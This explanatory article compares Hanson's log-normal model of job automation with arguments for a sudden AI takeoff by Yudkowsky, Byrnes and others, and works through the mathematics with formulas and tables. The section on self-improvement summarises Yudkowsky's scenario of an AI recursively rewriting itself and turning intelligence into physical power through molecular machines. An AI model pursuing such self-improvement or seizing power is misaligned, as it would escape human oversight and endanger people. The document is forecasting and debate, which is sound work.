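# Log-normal models of technological progress versus sudden takeoff in AI development

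## What the models claim and the terms they use

Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, and people who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether this growth must have sudden effects. The economist Robin Hanson argues that it need not, because human jobs differ so widely in difficulty that exponential gains in computing produce only steady automation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, expects AI to go suddenly from modest to overwhelming ability, perhaps by improving itself. The researchers Paul Christiano and Tom Davidson expect smooth progress that may still be very fast.

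Hanson wrote *Lognormal Jobs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, in response to an argument he often encountered. The argument is that computers improve exponentially, so their social impact must be exponential too, and the first substantial effects mean that "a tsunami is about to hit". Whether that inference holds depends on some simple mathematics and on a few terms that participants in the debate have not always used in the same sense.

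### Exponential growth and orders of magnitude

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. If it starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 1,024 after ten years. Linear growth adds a fixed amount each period, so a quantity that starts at 1 and gains 1 every year reaches 11 in the same time.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the exponent to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 10 is 1 and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. The numbers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are therefore equally spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each step between them is a factor of ten, called an order of magnitude. A doubling is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, whether it is from 1 to 2 or from 512 to 1,024.

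Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A computer that becomes ten times as powerful every five years moves up the scale at a constant rate of one order of magnitude every five years. At that rate, computers would become able to do human tasks a few at a time if the tasks' difficulty is spread over many orders of magnitude, but nearly all of them within a few years if it falls within a short stretch of the scale.

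### The log-normal distribution

In a log-normal distribution, all values are positive and their logarithms follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The spread, written σ, is the standard deviation of those logarithms. With base-10 logarithms, σ is measured in orders of magnitude. If the median is 100 and σ is one order of magnitude, about 68% of values lie between 10 and 1,000, and about 95% lie between 1 and 10,000. The distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary scale most values cluster near the bottom and a long tail extends to the right. The tail raises the average to about 1,400, fourteen times the median, and only one value in eight is above the average.

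A log-normal variable is one whose logarithm is normally distributed. The name misleads people, and Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025), in *Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide for pharmacologists, warn against reading it as "the logarithm of a normal variable". They think "antilognormal" would have been a better word.

Log-normal distributions tend to appear where many independent causes multiply. Motulsky and colleagues simulated a thousand throws of four dice and tabulated the sum and product of each throw. The sums were distributed symmetrically, while the products were skewed. The average sum of four dice is 14, midway between the minimum of 4 and the maximum of 24, whereas the average product is only about 150 in a range from 1 to 1,296.

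The general explanation takes one step, which *Mechanisms for log normal concentration distributions in the environment* applies to substances in nature. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

log(x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ) = log x₁ + log x₂ + … + log xₙ

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities tends towards a bell curve, as long as a few of them don't dominate the sum. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so it tends towards a bell curve under the same conditions, and the product itself tends towards a log-normal distribution.

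If the computing a job needs is the product of many separate requirements, there is therefore reason to expect job difficulty to be roughly log-normal. If the requirements instead add up, and most jobs share one that is much larger than all the others, the totals will be close together rather than spread over a wide log-normal distribution. The theorem also doesn't determine the width of the distribution, which could be a tenth of an order of magnitude or five. When the spread is very small, as it is for women's heights, a log-normal curve hardly differs from an ordinary bell curve, and both fit the data.

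### Three uses of "log-normal"

The term turns up in this literature in connection with three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Hanson mainly uses the log-normal distribution to describe the difficulty of tasks. He supposes that each kind of job requires a particular level of computing power before a computer can replace the human who does it, and that these levels are log-normally distributed across jobs.

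Hanson also uses the term for the sizes of innovations. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a 2018 Overcoming Bias post, he measures the size of a research advance by the number of citations its paper receives. He relied on *Universality of citation distributions* (2008), which reported that when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the results from different disciplines fall on nearly the same log-normal curve. The curve's standard deviation is about half an order of magnitude, so a paper one standard deviation above the median has about three times the median number of citations. This distribution bears on the lumpiness of progress, meaning how far progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. It has no bearing on how hard a job such as plumbing is to automate, so one could accept a log-normal distribution for either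 and reject it for the other.

Forecasters also use log-normal distributions to express their own uncertainty. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), Martin and Eth planned to use one to estimate how fast the economy would grow after human-level AI arrived, because they were unsure of the answer by several orders of magnitude. The distribution would describe their beliefs about a single unknown growth rate, so a wide one is not evidence for gradual change. A seismologist, for example, may be unsure by decades when a fault will slip and still be confident that the slip will take seconds.

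None of these is a growth curve, because a log-normal distribution has no time axis. Turning Hanson's distribution of jobs into a forecast requires a separate assumption about how fast computing improves. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, the middle 68% of jobs span two orders of magnitude. For the same distribution, computing crosses that range in twenty years if it improves tenfold every ten years, and in two years if it improves tenfold every year.

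### Capability, the share of tasks, and economic effect

"Progress in AI" can mean at least three quantities, which can change at different rates. Capability is what AI systems can do, measured by tests or by a proxy such as computing power. The share of tasks AI could do is the fraction of human work that existing systems could take over, often weighted by economic value. Economic effect is the change in output, wages and employment once people use the systems.

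A small example shows how the first two differ. Suppose capability, measured in computing power, rises from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000 in equal steps of time, and task difficulty follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The share of tasks within reach then rises from 16% to 50%, 84% and 98%. Capability grows at a constant exponential rate, but the share gains 34 percentage points, then 34, then 14. It follows an S-shaped curve that must flatten because the share cannot exceed 100%.

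Econlib (2011) responded to Hanson's claim that exponentially better computers have merely linear economic effects by arguing that a long S-curve can look like a straight line for quite a while near the bottom, until the curvature starts to matter. The decades of steady automation that Hanson's model predicts would therefore also appear early on under a model in which the pace later picks up.

Economic and social effects can lag behind the share of tasks AI could do, and they can also change more abruptly than that share does. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes a "capabilities takeoff" from an "impact takeoff". Its main measure counts the tasks AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone has automated them, because regulation, caution and the slow reorganisation of firms can hold back use. Commenters on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post about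 jobs raised similar points. One quoted the economist James Bessen, who observed that the number of bank tellers did not fall as banks installed cash machines. Another thought jobs could disappear at a steady rate and still bring abrupt political change once displaced workers made up a large enough share of the population.

### Takeoff: how fast and how sudden

Takeoff is the passage from AI with modest effects to AI that can do nearly all human work or more. Definitions of its start and end vary. Davidson measures it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate 100%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts later, at human-level AI, and ends at AI that radically surpasses humans. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes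 months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. *Takeoff*, a chapter in CeSIA's AI safety textbook, uses "slow" for gradual improvement over months or years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

A takeoff can be fast or slow, and at either speed it can continue the earlier trend or break with it. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* defines a discontinuity as a very large and very sudden jump in capability, much quicker than a projection of the previous trend would imply. The jump need not be a gap in the mathematical sense. CeSIA treats continuity as a measure of surprise, based on whether an observer who extended the existing curve could have predicted the change.

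| | The earlier trend continues | The earlier trend breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Over in months or less** | Growth speeds up smoothly, with each doubling taking less time than the one before | One discovery carries a weak system past human ability in a week |
| **Takes decades** | AI becomes able to do another one or two per cent of tasks each year | Rare large jumps, with years of ordinary progress between them |

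A sudden takeoff, or "foom", lasts days to months and breaks sharply from the earlier trend, so it belongs in the upper right of the table. A continuous takeoff has no such break but may still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is close in height to the points a millimetre away.

*Modelling Continuous Progress* illustrates the difference with a simple simulation, which has separate settings for how abruptly AI begins contributing to its own improvement and how strong that contribution becomes. When the results were scaled to an economy that doubles every 23 years, a gradual beginning produced successive doublings of about nine years, four years and one year. An abrupt beginning produced two doublings of 23 years and then one of about a year. Both economies ended up growing very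 fast, but only the first sped up gradually enough to give warning. The specific numbers are weak evidence, since the author settled on the second set of parameters he tried and called the scaling to the real economy "irresponsible".

The gradual economy in that simulation also reached its fast phase sooner. This is why the older term for a continuous takeoff, "slow", has caused much confusion. In a LessWrong post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon complains that newcomers hear "slow" and conclude that powerful AI is a long way off. But in a smooth takeoff, early AI systems help to build later ones, which could well make powerful AI arrive sooner. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

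In his post on lumpiness, Hanson writes that he too expects rapid change once AI is powerful enough to replace most human workers. He expects that change to spread across the world, while Yudkowsky's side expects it to concentrate in one system that outruns all the others. In Martin and Eth's summary, Hanson predicts that the economy will eventually double every few weeks or months, but he does not predict a discontinuity or runaway self-improvement.

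### The dispute since 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they both wrote for. The exchange became known as the Foom Debate, and they later debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In 2011 Hanson still described automation as "slow, methodical" and denied that any threshold was near. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument for a fast takeoff to a much wider public.

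In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without records of human games and surpassed every earlier player. Yudkowsky took it as evidence for sudden takeoff, and Hanson answered that a single large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of the typical size of advances. Christiano argued for a continuous takeoff in 2018 and debated it with Yudkowsky in 2021. Davidson's 2023 model quantified that case, and from then on more of the debate concerned measurable things, such as how much computing a given gain in ability requires and how much AI speeds up research.

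*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and reaching superhuman ability soon afterwards. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the same forecasters judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. They also changed their forecasting model to allow for the training that developers need to do before a software improvement takes effect, which lowered the forecast chance of a very fast takeoff.

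## The log-normal model: exponential computing, steady automation

In *Lognormal Jobs* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that exponentially improving computers can displace workers at a roughly constant rate. The levels of computing power that different jobs require form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and exponential growth moves computing power the same distance along that scale each year. If the bell curve is wide, computers therefore become powerful enough to do about as many additional jobs one year as the next.

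Hanson allows that jobs may clump together on the scale, which would produce "bursts and lulls". If computing gains half an order of magnitude a year and a tenth of all jobs lie within one half-order of magnitude, computers would become able to do that tenth in a single year. A lull would follow if the next stretch held few jobs. Hanson thinks the rate could still be fairly steady over the long run, which he says is "roughly what we do see". Critics answer that one very large clump may lie ahead, because many jobs use a large part of the human brain.

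He gives little evidence for the log-normal shape beyond links showing that many other things have it. One commenter on Overcoming Bias found the linked article persuasive because its authors looked for original measurements that fit a normal curve but not a log-normal one, and found none. Another thought that incomes and health costs are log-normal because of network effects in society, which may not apply to the difficulty of jobs. The argument depends far more on the width of the distribution of jobs than on its exact shape, and neither comment addresses the width.

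### The argument as a formula

The post contains no equations, and the formula below is this reference's own, not Hanson's. Let x₀ be the base-10 logarithm of the computing power available at the start. It rises by g orders of magnitude a year, so after t years it stands at x₀ + g·t. Let μ be the logarithm of the computing that the median job requires, and σ the spread of the jobs around it. The share of jobs that computers could do is then

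share(t) = Φ((x₀ + g·t − μ)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the fraction of a bell curve below a given point. The expression inside the outer brackets is the distance between available computing and the median job, in standard deviations.

The share rises fastest at the median, where a standard bell curve is about 0.4 high:

peak rate ≈ 0.4·g/σ per year

The points below which 10% and 90% of a bell curve lie are 2.56 standard deviations apart, and computing covers g/σ standard deviations each year. So

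time from 10% to 90% ≈ 2.56·σ/g years

Suppose g is 0.5, so computing power roughly triples each year. With a spread of three orders of magnitude, the share takes about 15 years to rise from 10% to 90% and never grows by more than about 6.7 percentage points a year. With a spread of half an order of magnitude, the same rise takes about 2.6 years and peaks at 40 percentage points a year.

| Years from the halfway point | Share within reach, σ = 3 | Share within reach, σ = 0.5 |
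|---|---|---|
| 12 before | 2% | 0% |
| 6 before | 16% | 0% |
| 3 before | 31% | 0.1% |
| 1 before | 43% | 16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 after | 57% | 84% |
| 3 after | 69% | 99.9% |
| 6 after | 84% | 100% |

Both columns assume a log-normal distribution and the same exponential growth in computing. In the right-hand column, almost no jobs can be automated three years before half of them can, which is close to the tsunami that Hanson set out to refute. The pace of automation depends only on σ/g, the ratio of the distribution's spread to the growth rate of computing. A spread of three orders of magnitude gives the same 2.6 years if computing grows by three orders of magnitude a year.

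In 2011, an Econlib reader who signed as jb used almost the same model to predict a tipping point. In jb's version, machine IQ rises linearly, human IQs follow a bell curve, and machines replace everyone at or below their own level. The tipping point comes as machine IQ passes through the 70s, 80s and 90s. Because IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, machines that gained five points a year would go from outperforming 10% of people to outperforming 90% in under eight years, while machines that gained one point a year would need 38. Hanson and jb could accept the same equations and still disagree about whether to worry, because they have different values of σ/g in mind.

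### How much of the path is straight

The steady rate that Hanson describes holds only near the middle of the distribution. While the share of jobs within reach of automation is between 31% and 69%, it rises at 88% or more of its peak rate. When the share is only 16%, the rate is 61% of the peak, and at 2% it is 14%. Past the middle, the rate falls in the same way. A commenter on Overcoming Bias raised a related concern that the conclusion needs a large spread and applies only to the left-hand side of the distribution.

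Early on, the share's growth looks more exponential than linear. With σ = 3 and g = 0.5, the share grows by nearly half in one year, from 2.3% to 3.3%. In the year after it reaches 50%, it grows by only about an eighth. Someone watching from the far left of Hanson's curve would therefore see automation accelerate for years, and could not tell from the acceleration alone whether the distribution was wide or narrow.

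Hanson inferred from the history of automation that the distribution is wide. His *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015) reviewed Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*. Ford feared that falling hardware prices would let computers displace many jobs quickly if those jobs all required roughly the same computing power. Hanson answered that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of job displacement had "held pretty steady". He concluded that jobs vary greatly in the computing power they require and lie "rather evenly" along that scale, and he saw no particular reason to expect a big clump of jobs just ahead.

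This inference requires a very wide distribution. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it grew by about 10.5 orders of magnitude in 70 years. For the displacement rate to stay within 12% of its peak throughout, those 10.5 orders of magnitude would have to fit within one standard deviation. Computers would also have become able to do about 38% of all jobs in that time.

If jobs were spread evenly across orders of magnitude of computing power, automation could be steady without computers having taken over so many jobs, but the spread would have to be very wide. Suppose computers took over a fifth of jobs while they gained 10.5 orders of magnitude. At the same density, the other four-fifths would extend over another 42 orders of magnitude. Human brains already do all of these jobs, so it is hard to see how the hardest could require that much computing power. Either computers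 have displaced far more work than this example supposes, or jobs are more densely spaced over the range computers have yet to cover. A steady past rate is evidence about the jobs that computers have already automated, and Hanson's claim about the rest is an extrapolation.

Hanson also had no measured rate of job automation. In the same review he wrote that he would like to see a time series of how fast automation had displaced jobs, and that an unusually high and rising rate would be "an omen worth noticing". He later studied data on the automation of American jobs.

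### Whether progress stays constant

The formula treats g as a constant, but there are reasons to think it could rise or fall. In 2015 Hanson thought it was falling, because hardware gains had been slowing and he expected software gains to slow as a result.

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the computing used to train AI models has doubled every six months. That is 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, four times as fast as doubling every two years. With a spread of three orders of magnitude, automation would take 51 years to go from 10% to 90% at the slower pace and less than 13 at the faster one. Even if Hanson is right about the width of the distribution, expectations based on the decades of slower growth would badly underestimate the speed of automation in the later period.

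Hanson's model, however, concerns the computing power needed to do a job, whereas training compute is what developers use to build a system. Training compute has also grown partly because companies invest more money. Windows on Theory points out that exponential growth in inputs, such as this investment, becomes exponentially harder to sustain and soon impossible, although investment showed no sign of slowing in November 2025.

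A slowdown would stretch out the later part of the curve. If σ is again 3 and 10% of jobs are within reach at the start, ten years of progress at 0.6 orders of magnitude a year raise the share to 76%. If progress then slows to a doubling every two years, reaching 90% takes eleven more years instead of three.

Hanson also expects falling fertility to slow progress. In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he argues that the rate of innovation depends on population, which he thinks will plausibly peak in about thirty years. Innovation would then "grind to a halt" and might not restart for centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrives before the population falls too far, so that machines could replace the missing people. On this view, harder jobs that aren't automated soon may not be automated for a very long time.

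AI could instead speed up its own development, so that g rises as x rises. Automation could then be fast even across a wide distribution, because each further order of magnitude of computing would take less time to reach than the last.

### One number for difficulty

Hanson's model gives each job a single number, the computing power at which a computer can replace the worker. Hardware alone doesn't determine that point, as he has often said. Quartz quotes his reminder that AI "takes software, not just hardware" and gives the honeybee as an example, since computers had long matched its brain in raw power. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he similarly said that researchers had enough hardware but still could not solve all the small, messy problems that insects handle.

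One remedy is to measure effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If hardware gains 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and better algorithms add 0.3, g is 0.5. Software can contribute more than hardware. A commenter on Overcoming Bias remembered an old article on fluid simulation, according to which better algorithms had reduced the computing needed faster than hardware had improved.

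This works well when a software advance makes every job easier to automate by the same factor, but many advances are more selective. A better method for recognising images makes some jobs much easier to automate and leaves others unchanged, so it changes the distribution as well as the position of computers on it. If many jobs depended on that one method, they all become possible to automate together, even if nobody would have called them a clump beforehand. The same commenter suspected that self-driving vehicles were held back less by a lack of computing power than by not knowing how to solve the problem. If so, a driver's job has no fixed place on the scale until someone finds the solution.

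Steady automation would require the missing software to arrive piecemeal, as well as a wide spread of hardware requirements. Hanson believes the software will arrive this way, because he thinks that intelligence consists of many tools that are not fully general and that most innovation comes in small steps. His model works as a forecast only if this separate claim about the sizes of advances is also true.

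### What happens to displaced workers

A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected to the word "linear", arguing that as computing moves up the left side of the bell curve, the number of jobs displaced each year rises roughly linearly, so the total grows quadratically. This is right for part of the curve. With σ = 3 and g = 0.5, the share of jobs within reach grows by about 2.2 percentage points a year when it is at 7%, by 4.0 points a year three years later, and by 5.9 points a year three years after that. The rate rises by almost the same amount in each interval.

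Hanson accepted the objection for the original jobs. But he replied that displaced workers move to the jobs that remain, so the percentage of workers displaced each year "should stay pretty constant in the middle of the distribution". The profits from displacing them should also stay a constant percentage.

His reply takes the steady quantity to be the risk that a person working today will lose their job this year, rather than the share of the original jobs automated each year. In the simplest version of the model, displaced workers spread across the remaining jobs in proportion to how many people did those jobs at the start, and this risk rises over time. The percentage of workers displaced each year is the yearly gain in the share of jobs automated, divided by the share left. With the same numbers as before, it is about 5% when computers can do 16% of the original jobs, 13% when they can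 do half and 25% when they can do 84%. Fewer of the original jobs disappear each year in the second half of the process, but displaced workers have fewer jobs to move to, and those still employed are increasingly crowded into work that computers will soon be able to do.

Hanson could still be right if workers move mainly to the hardest jobs, or if the economy keeps creating new jobs that are well beyond what computers can do. In his review of Ford's book, he notes that automation has replaced jobs for centuries, yet workers found new ones and the economy never "imploded." If that continues, new jobs will be added at the top of the distribution as computers take over those at the bottom. Whether the risk of displacement stays steady then depends on how people and firms respond, which cannot be determined from a distribution of existing jobs.

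### Hanson's own limits on the model

In 2015 Hanson asked why people who lost their jobs to a burst of automation that took "most but not all jobs" would not switch to the rest. They could do so only while some jobs remained, and Hanson agreed with Ford that robots would plausibly become good enough in the long run to take "pretty much all jobs". He expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all workers, so his account of steady automation covers only the period before full automation.

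In October 2011, the Econlib blogger who raised the S-curve objection quoted Hanson on how machines were "slowly chipping away" at human jobs. Hanson replied in the comments that he expected a speedup and a "big sudden effect" at some time in the next hundred years, but not soon. He did not say in the comment what would cause it. The two men disagreed less than the blog post suggested, since both expected the trend line to bend and Hanson disagreed about when.

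In *robots took most jobs insurance* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls it plausible, though far from obvious, that machines will someday displace almost everyone from their jobs, and "not crazy" to think this might happen relatively suddenly and without much warning. He proposes insurance against it, and suggests that it pay out if the labour force participation rate falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years.

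Under the insurance scheme, a fund splits a broad portfolio of stocks, bonds and property into two assets. Workers buy the one that pays out if sudden automation happens before a given date, and investors buy the one that pays out if it doesn't. The price of the workers' asset, as a fraction of the whole portfolio's price, would serve as a public estimate of the chance of sudden automation by that date. Hanson estimates that covering a 1% yearly risk of losing a $30,000 wage would cost about $300 a year. He is also pretty sure that most investors regard the risk as remote.

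His trigger could occur even if the log-normal model is correct throughout, because employment can fall abruptly while the share of jobs that computers can do climbs steadily. Participation stays high as long as displaced workers find other jobs, but it collapses when the remaining jobs run out or no longer pay enough to live on. The model has no term for when this happens.

### His forecasts, from 2015 to 2026

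The log-normal model can give a date for human-level AI only if we know how far computing now is from the median job. Hanson has estimated the date by other means. For years he informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the previous 20 years. In 2015 he reported that a typical answer was 5–10% of the way to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, a subfield would need two to four centuries to get all the way there. He expected a broadly capable AI to take even longer, because it probably needs human-level ability in most subfields. This is hard to reconcile with his 2011 expectation of a big, sudden effect within a century, unless he had some other cause in mind.

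When AI Impacts interviewed Robin Hanson in 2019, he still thought that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He linked this to his view that progress is not lumpy. If AI could arrive in one leap at any time and the average wait were two centuries, the chance would be about half a per cent each year, which he thought high enough to justify preparing immediately. If progress instead comes in many small steps and the field is at most halfway, the chance that it covers the remaining distance in five years is much smaller. The argument follows from its premises, but it depends heavily on AI researchers' own sense of how far their field had come.

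In November 2022, on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Hanson said that waves of excitement about AI had come roughly every 30 years and that the boom of the 2010s was near its tail end or at least past its peak. He put the probability of very fast AI progress above one in a thousand but wasn't sure how far above. OpenAI released ChatGPT six days later, and investment in AI was still growing rapidly three years after that. The 30-year cycle failed as a guide to this boom. This counts against the method Hanson used to judge that little was about to change, though it does not show that job difficulty is narrowly spread.

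In his 2026 Overcoming Bias post *this time is always different*, Hanson considers whether AI should be treated differently from earlier upheavals. The reasons people give for thinking so include that AI will merge into a single agent, that it cannot be forecast, that it will put people out of work and that it will bring faster change. Hanson rejects the first two and again recommends insurance against job loss. He does not deny that change may be faster, but argues that most big changes of recent centuries were also unprecedented in some respect, so greater speed alone does not make AI a special case.

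One commenter on Overcoming Bias thought Hanson seemed to have changed his mind, having previously placed human-level AI decades if not centuries away. Hanson answered, "I said nothing about timescales here."

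## The case for a sudden takeoff

Hanson's forecast of steady automation depends on jobs varying widely in difficulty, on computing improving at a constant rate, and on the missing software being developed piece by piece. People who expect a sudden takeoff reject at least one of these assumptions. Some think researchers will find a missing piece that makes AI able to do nearly all jobs at about the same time. Others think AI will start to improve itself, and that each gain will speed up the next.

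In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a formula that helps to separate the two routes:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of progress is the first divided by the second, so progress is ten times as fast with ten times the effort, or with the same effort on a problem that is ten times easier. The formula is only qualitative, since nobody has units for either quantity. Finding a missing piece would make recalcitrance fall sharply. Self-improvement raises optimisation power because the system joins the effort to improve it.

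### A missing piece

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues for the first route in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He doesn't believe that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind most chatbots, will ever become superintelligent. LLMs get most of their ability from imitating human text. He thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

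Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. The instructions for building it fit in the genome, which is rather small. People with this same brain design later invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to the tasks the brain evolved for. On this view, a compact and very general learning algorithm exists, and nobody yet knows how it works.

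Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind could be trained on about one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the computing that went into leading LLMs in 2022. He thinks that once the new method had done anything impressive, superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of research, which he contrasts with the millions in the *AI 2027* scenario. He expects this stage to last at most two years, and possibly no time at all if a single training run goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence. He expects the new method to arrive in 5 to 25 years, so he predicts a sudden takeoff, though not necessarily soon.

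A thousandfold drop in the computing each job requires would not by itself refute the log-normal model. Suppose the spread of job difficulty is three orders of magnitude and computers can do 16% of jobs. A sudden thousandfold drop would raise that share to 50%, the same gain as six years of progress at half an order of magnitude a year. Going from 16% to 98% would require a drop of nine orders of magnitude.

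More radically, Byrnes expects one AI design to work out any job for itself, much as people with nearly the same brain become surgeons or industrial designers. Jobs would then differ in how long the AI has to study, but hardly at all in the computing power it needs to be capable of learning them. Hanson's wide bell curve would narrow to a spike, and automation could be sudden even if computing improved no faster than before.

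One objection is that someone would already have found anything so valuable. Byrnes concedes that long-overdue breakthroughs are rare, but gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples. He adds that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. Another objection is that LLMs might find the missing piece themselves, which would make the discovery part of a gradual process of AI improving AI. Byrnes expected them to remain research aids like search engines and programming libraries. He says it wouldn't matter much to him if he were wrong, because his concern is what happens after the discovery.

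A commenter on the post made the stronger objection that the first versions of a new method are usually inefficient, so someone with a large computing cluster would get useful results well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the method with LLMs and have it imitate human work, which would produce weaker results sooner. The commenter notes that modern LLMs took many years of research to develop, even though a 30-page guide could convey their core.

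Byrnes had partly anticipated this, arguing that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that lets the new AI look impressive but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what that bottleneck would be. The commenter suggests efficiency, since going from a thousand times the brain's computing needs to parity could take a while. That seems plausible, and it would make progress fast but gradual instead of the jump Byrnes expects. In July 2026 Byrnes added that the long series of efficiency gains in LLMs comes largely from their reliance on data and computing, so he doesn't expect brain-like AI to repeat it.

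### A system that improves itself

The second route goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thinks Good set the starting point much too high, because an AI with poor general abilities might still program well enough to begin improving itself.

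In 2008 posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky explained why he expected self-improving AI to break with history. Natural selection produced brains, which did not then change how natural selection works. People invented science and used it to make further discoveries, but with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. In each case the process that made the improvements stayed nearly fixed, apart from rare changes such as sex or writing. An AI that understood and could rewrite its own code would have no such fixed process.

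In the log-normal model, this means that the rate of progress, g, rises with capability. Suppose again that the spread is three orders of magnitude. Going from 10% of jobs to 90% then takes about 7.7 orders of magnitude of progress, or 15 years at a constant half-order a year. If the first order of magnitude takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the same progress takes just under four years. The share of jobs AI can do rises from 10% to 39% in the first three and a half years, then to 90% in the last six months.

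That result depends heavily on the halving. If each order of magnitude takes only 10% less time than the one before, the passage takes about 11 years. Self-improvement can therefore produce a fairly gradual takeoff, and the dispute is about how large its returns are.

Yudkowsky expects an AI to gain a great deal from improving itself. In his 2013 scenario, it does better computer science than its inventors, on hardware it already has or can quickly rent, and reinvests the gains until it is far more intelligent than people. He allowed that this might take anything from seconds to years. The AI then finds a way to turn its intelligence into physical power. His example was that it might solve protein structure prediction and use the result to build molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020, but it was a specialised program and no such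 machines followed. Although this was only an example, it suggests that an advance that looks decisive beforehand can turn out to be one step among many.

Yudkowsky also expects few intermediate cases. He argues that a self-improving system should either stall or improve very quickly, because a moderate pace requires returns that diminish at just the right rate. In his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, he called that unlikely, but also wrote that the course of such a takeoff was too irregular to calculate. One reader objected that someone who cannot calculate the course cannot call the moderate outcome unlikely either. The objection has force, because a moderate takeoff is improbable only if the range of returns that produces it is narrow, and Yudkowsky had no measurement of that range.

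Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky puts too much weight on self-improvement. He argues that by the time AI is good enough at research to redesign itself, the same general competence will have made it good at everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten an already short takeoff.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Both routes draw on the difference between chimpanzees and people. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky stresses how limited evolution is. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of becoming universal, and takes some 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. He argues that if such a slow process could produce this gap in a few hundred thousand generations, competent engineers should not find the step from chimpanzee-level to human-level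 intelligence especially hard.

He also argues that the returns on intelligence did not diminish as human intelligence evolved. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When its algorithms became more efficient, evolution could have saved energy by shrinking the brain while keeping the same abilities. The brain grew instead, so additional thinking must still have been worth the extra energy. In a 2008 post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he suggested that one improvement had led to another, as when skill at modelling other minds improved our ancestors' models of their own.

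Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so he expects them to find and use even a crude form of whatever makes humans so capable. In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows what kinds of mind are possible. A few changes to an animal adapted to chimpanzee life produced one that could build nuclear power plants, without evolving separately for physics, chemistry and metallurgy. This supports the idea of a missing piece, but doesn't show that developers would find it all at once.

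Language also complicates the comparison between people and chimpanzees. Much of the difference comes from large populations sharing knowledge over many generations. A species can gain this ability only once, and AI trained on human writing already benefits from it. Yudkowsky considers this objection at length and replies that people may be barely past the threshold for sharing knowledge, and that AI systems could copy complete skills from one to another, whereas people have to teach them slowly. He admits that the historical record of growth can hardly settle the matter.

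The history of our species is also a poor guide to the speed of an AI takeoff. People with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. Byrnes is right that this makes the brain's later achievements a striking sign of generality, but it also means that general intelligence had modest effects for a long time. AI could move much faster because it runs on fast hardware and starts with our accumulated knowledge, but we can't estimate how much faster from the comparison with chimpanzees.

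### From the dull to the brilliant

Yudkowsky thinks the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence that also includes spiders, lizards and mice. AI could therefore seem stuck below the idiot for decades and then pass Einstein almost immediately. He thinks people are misled about AI because they tend to picture a scale that runs only from the idiot to Einstein.

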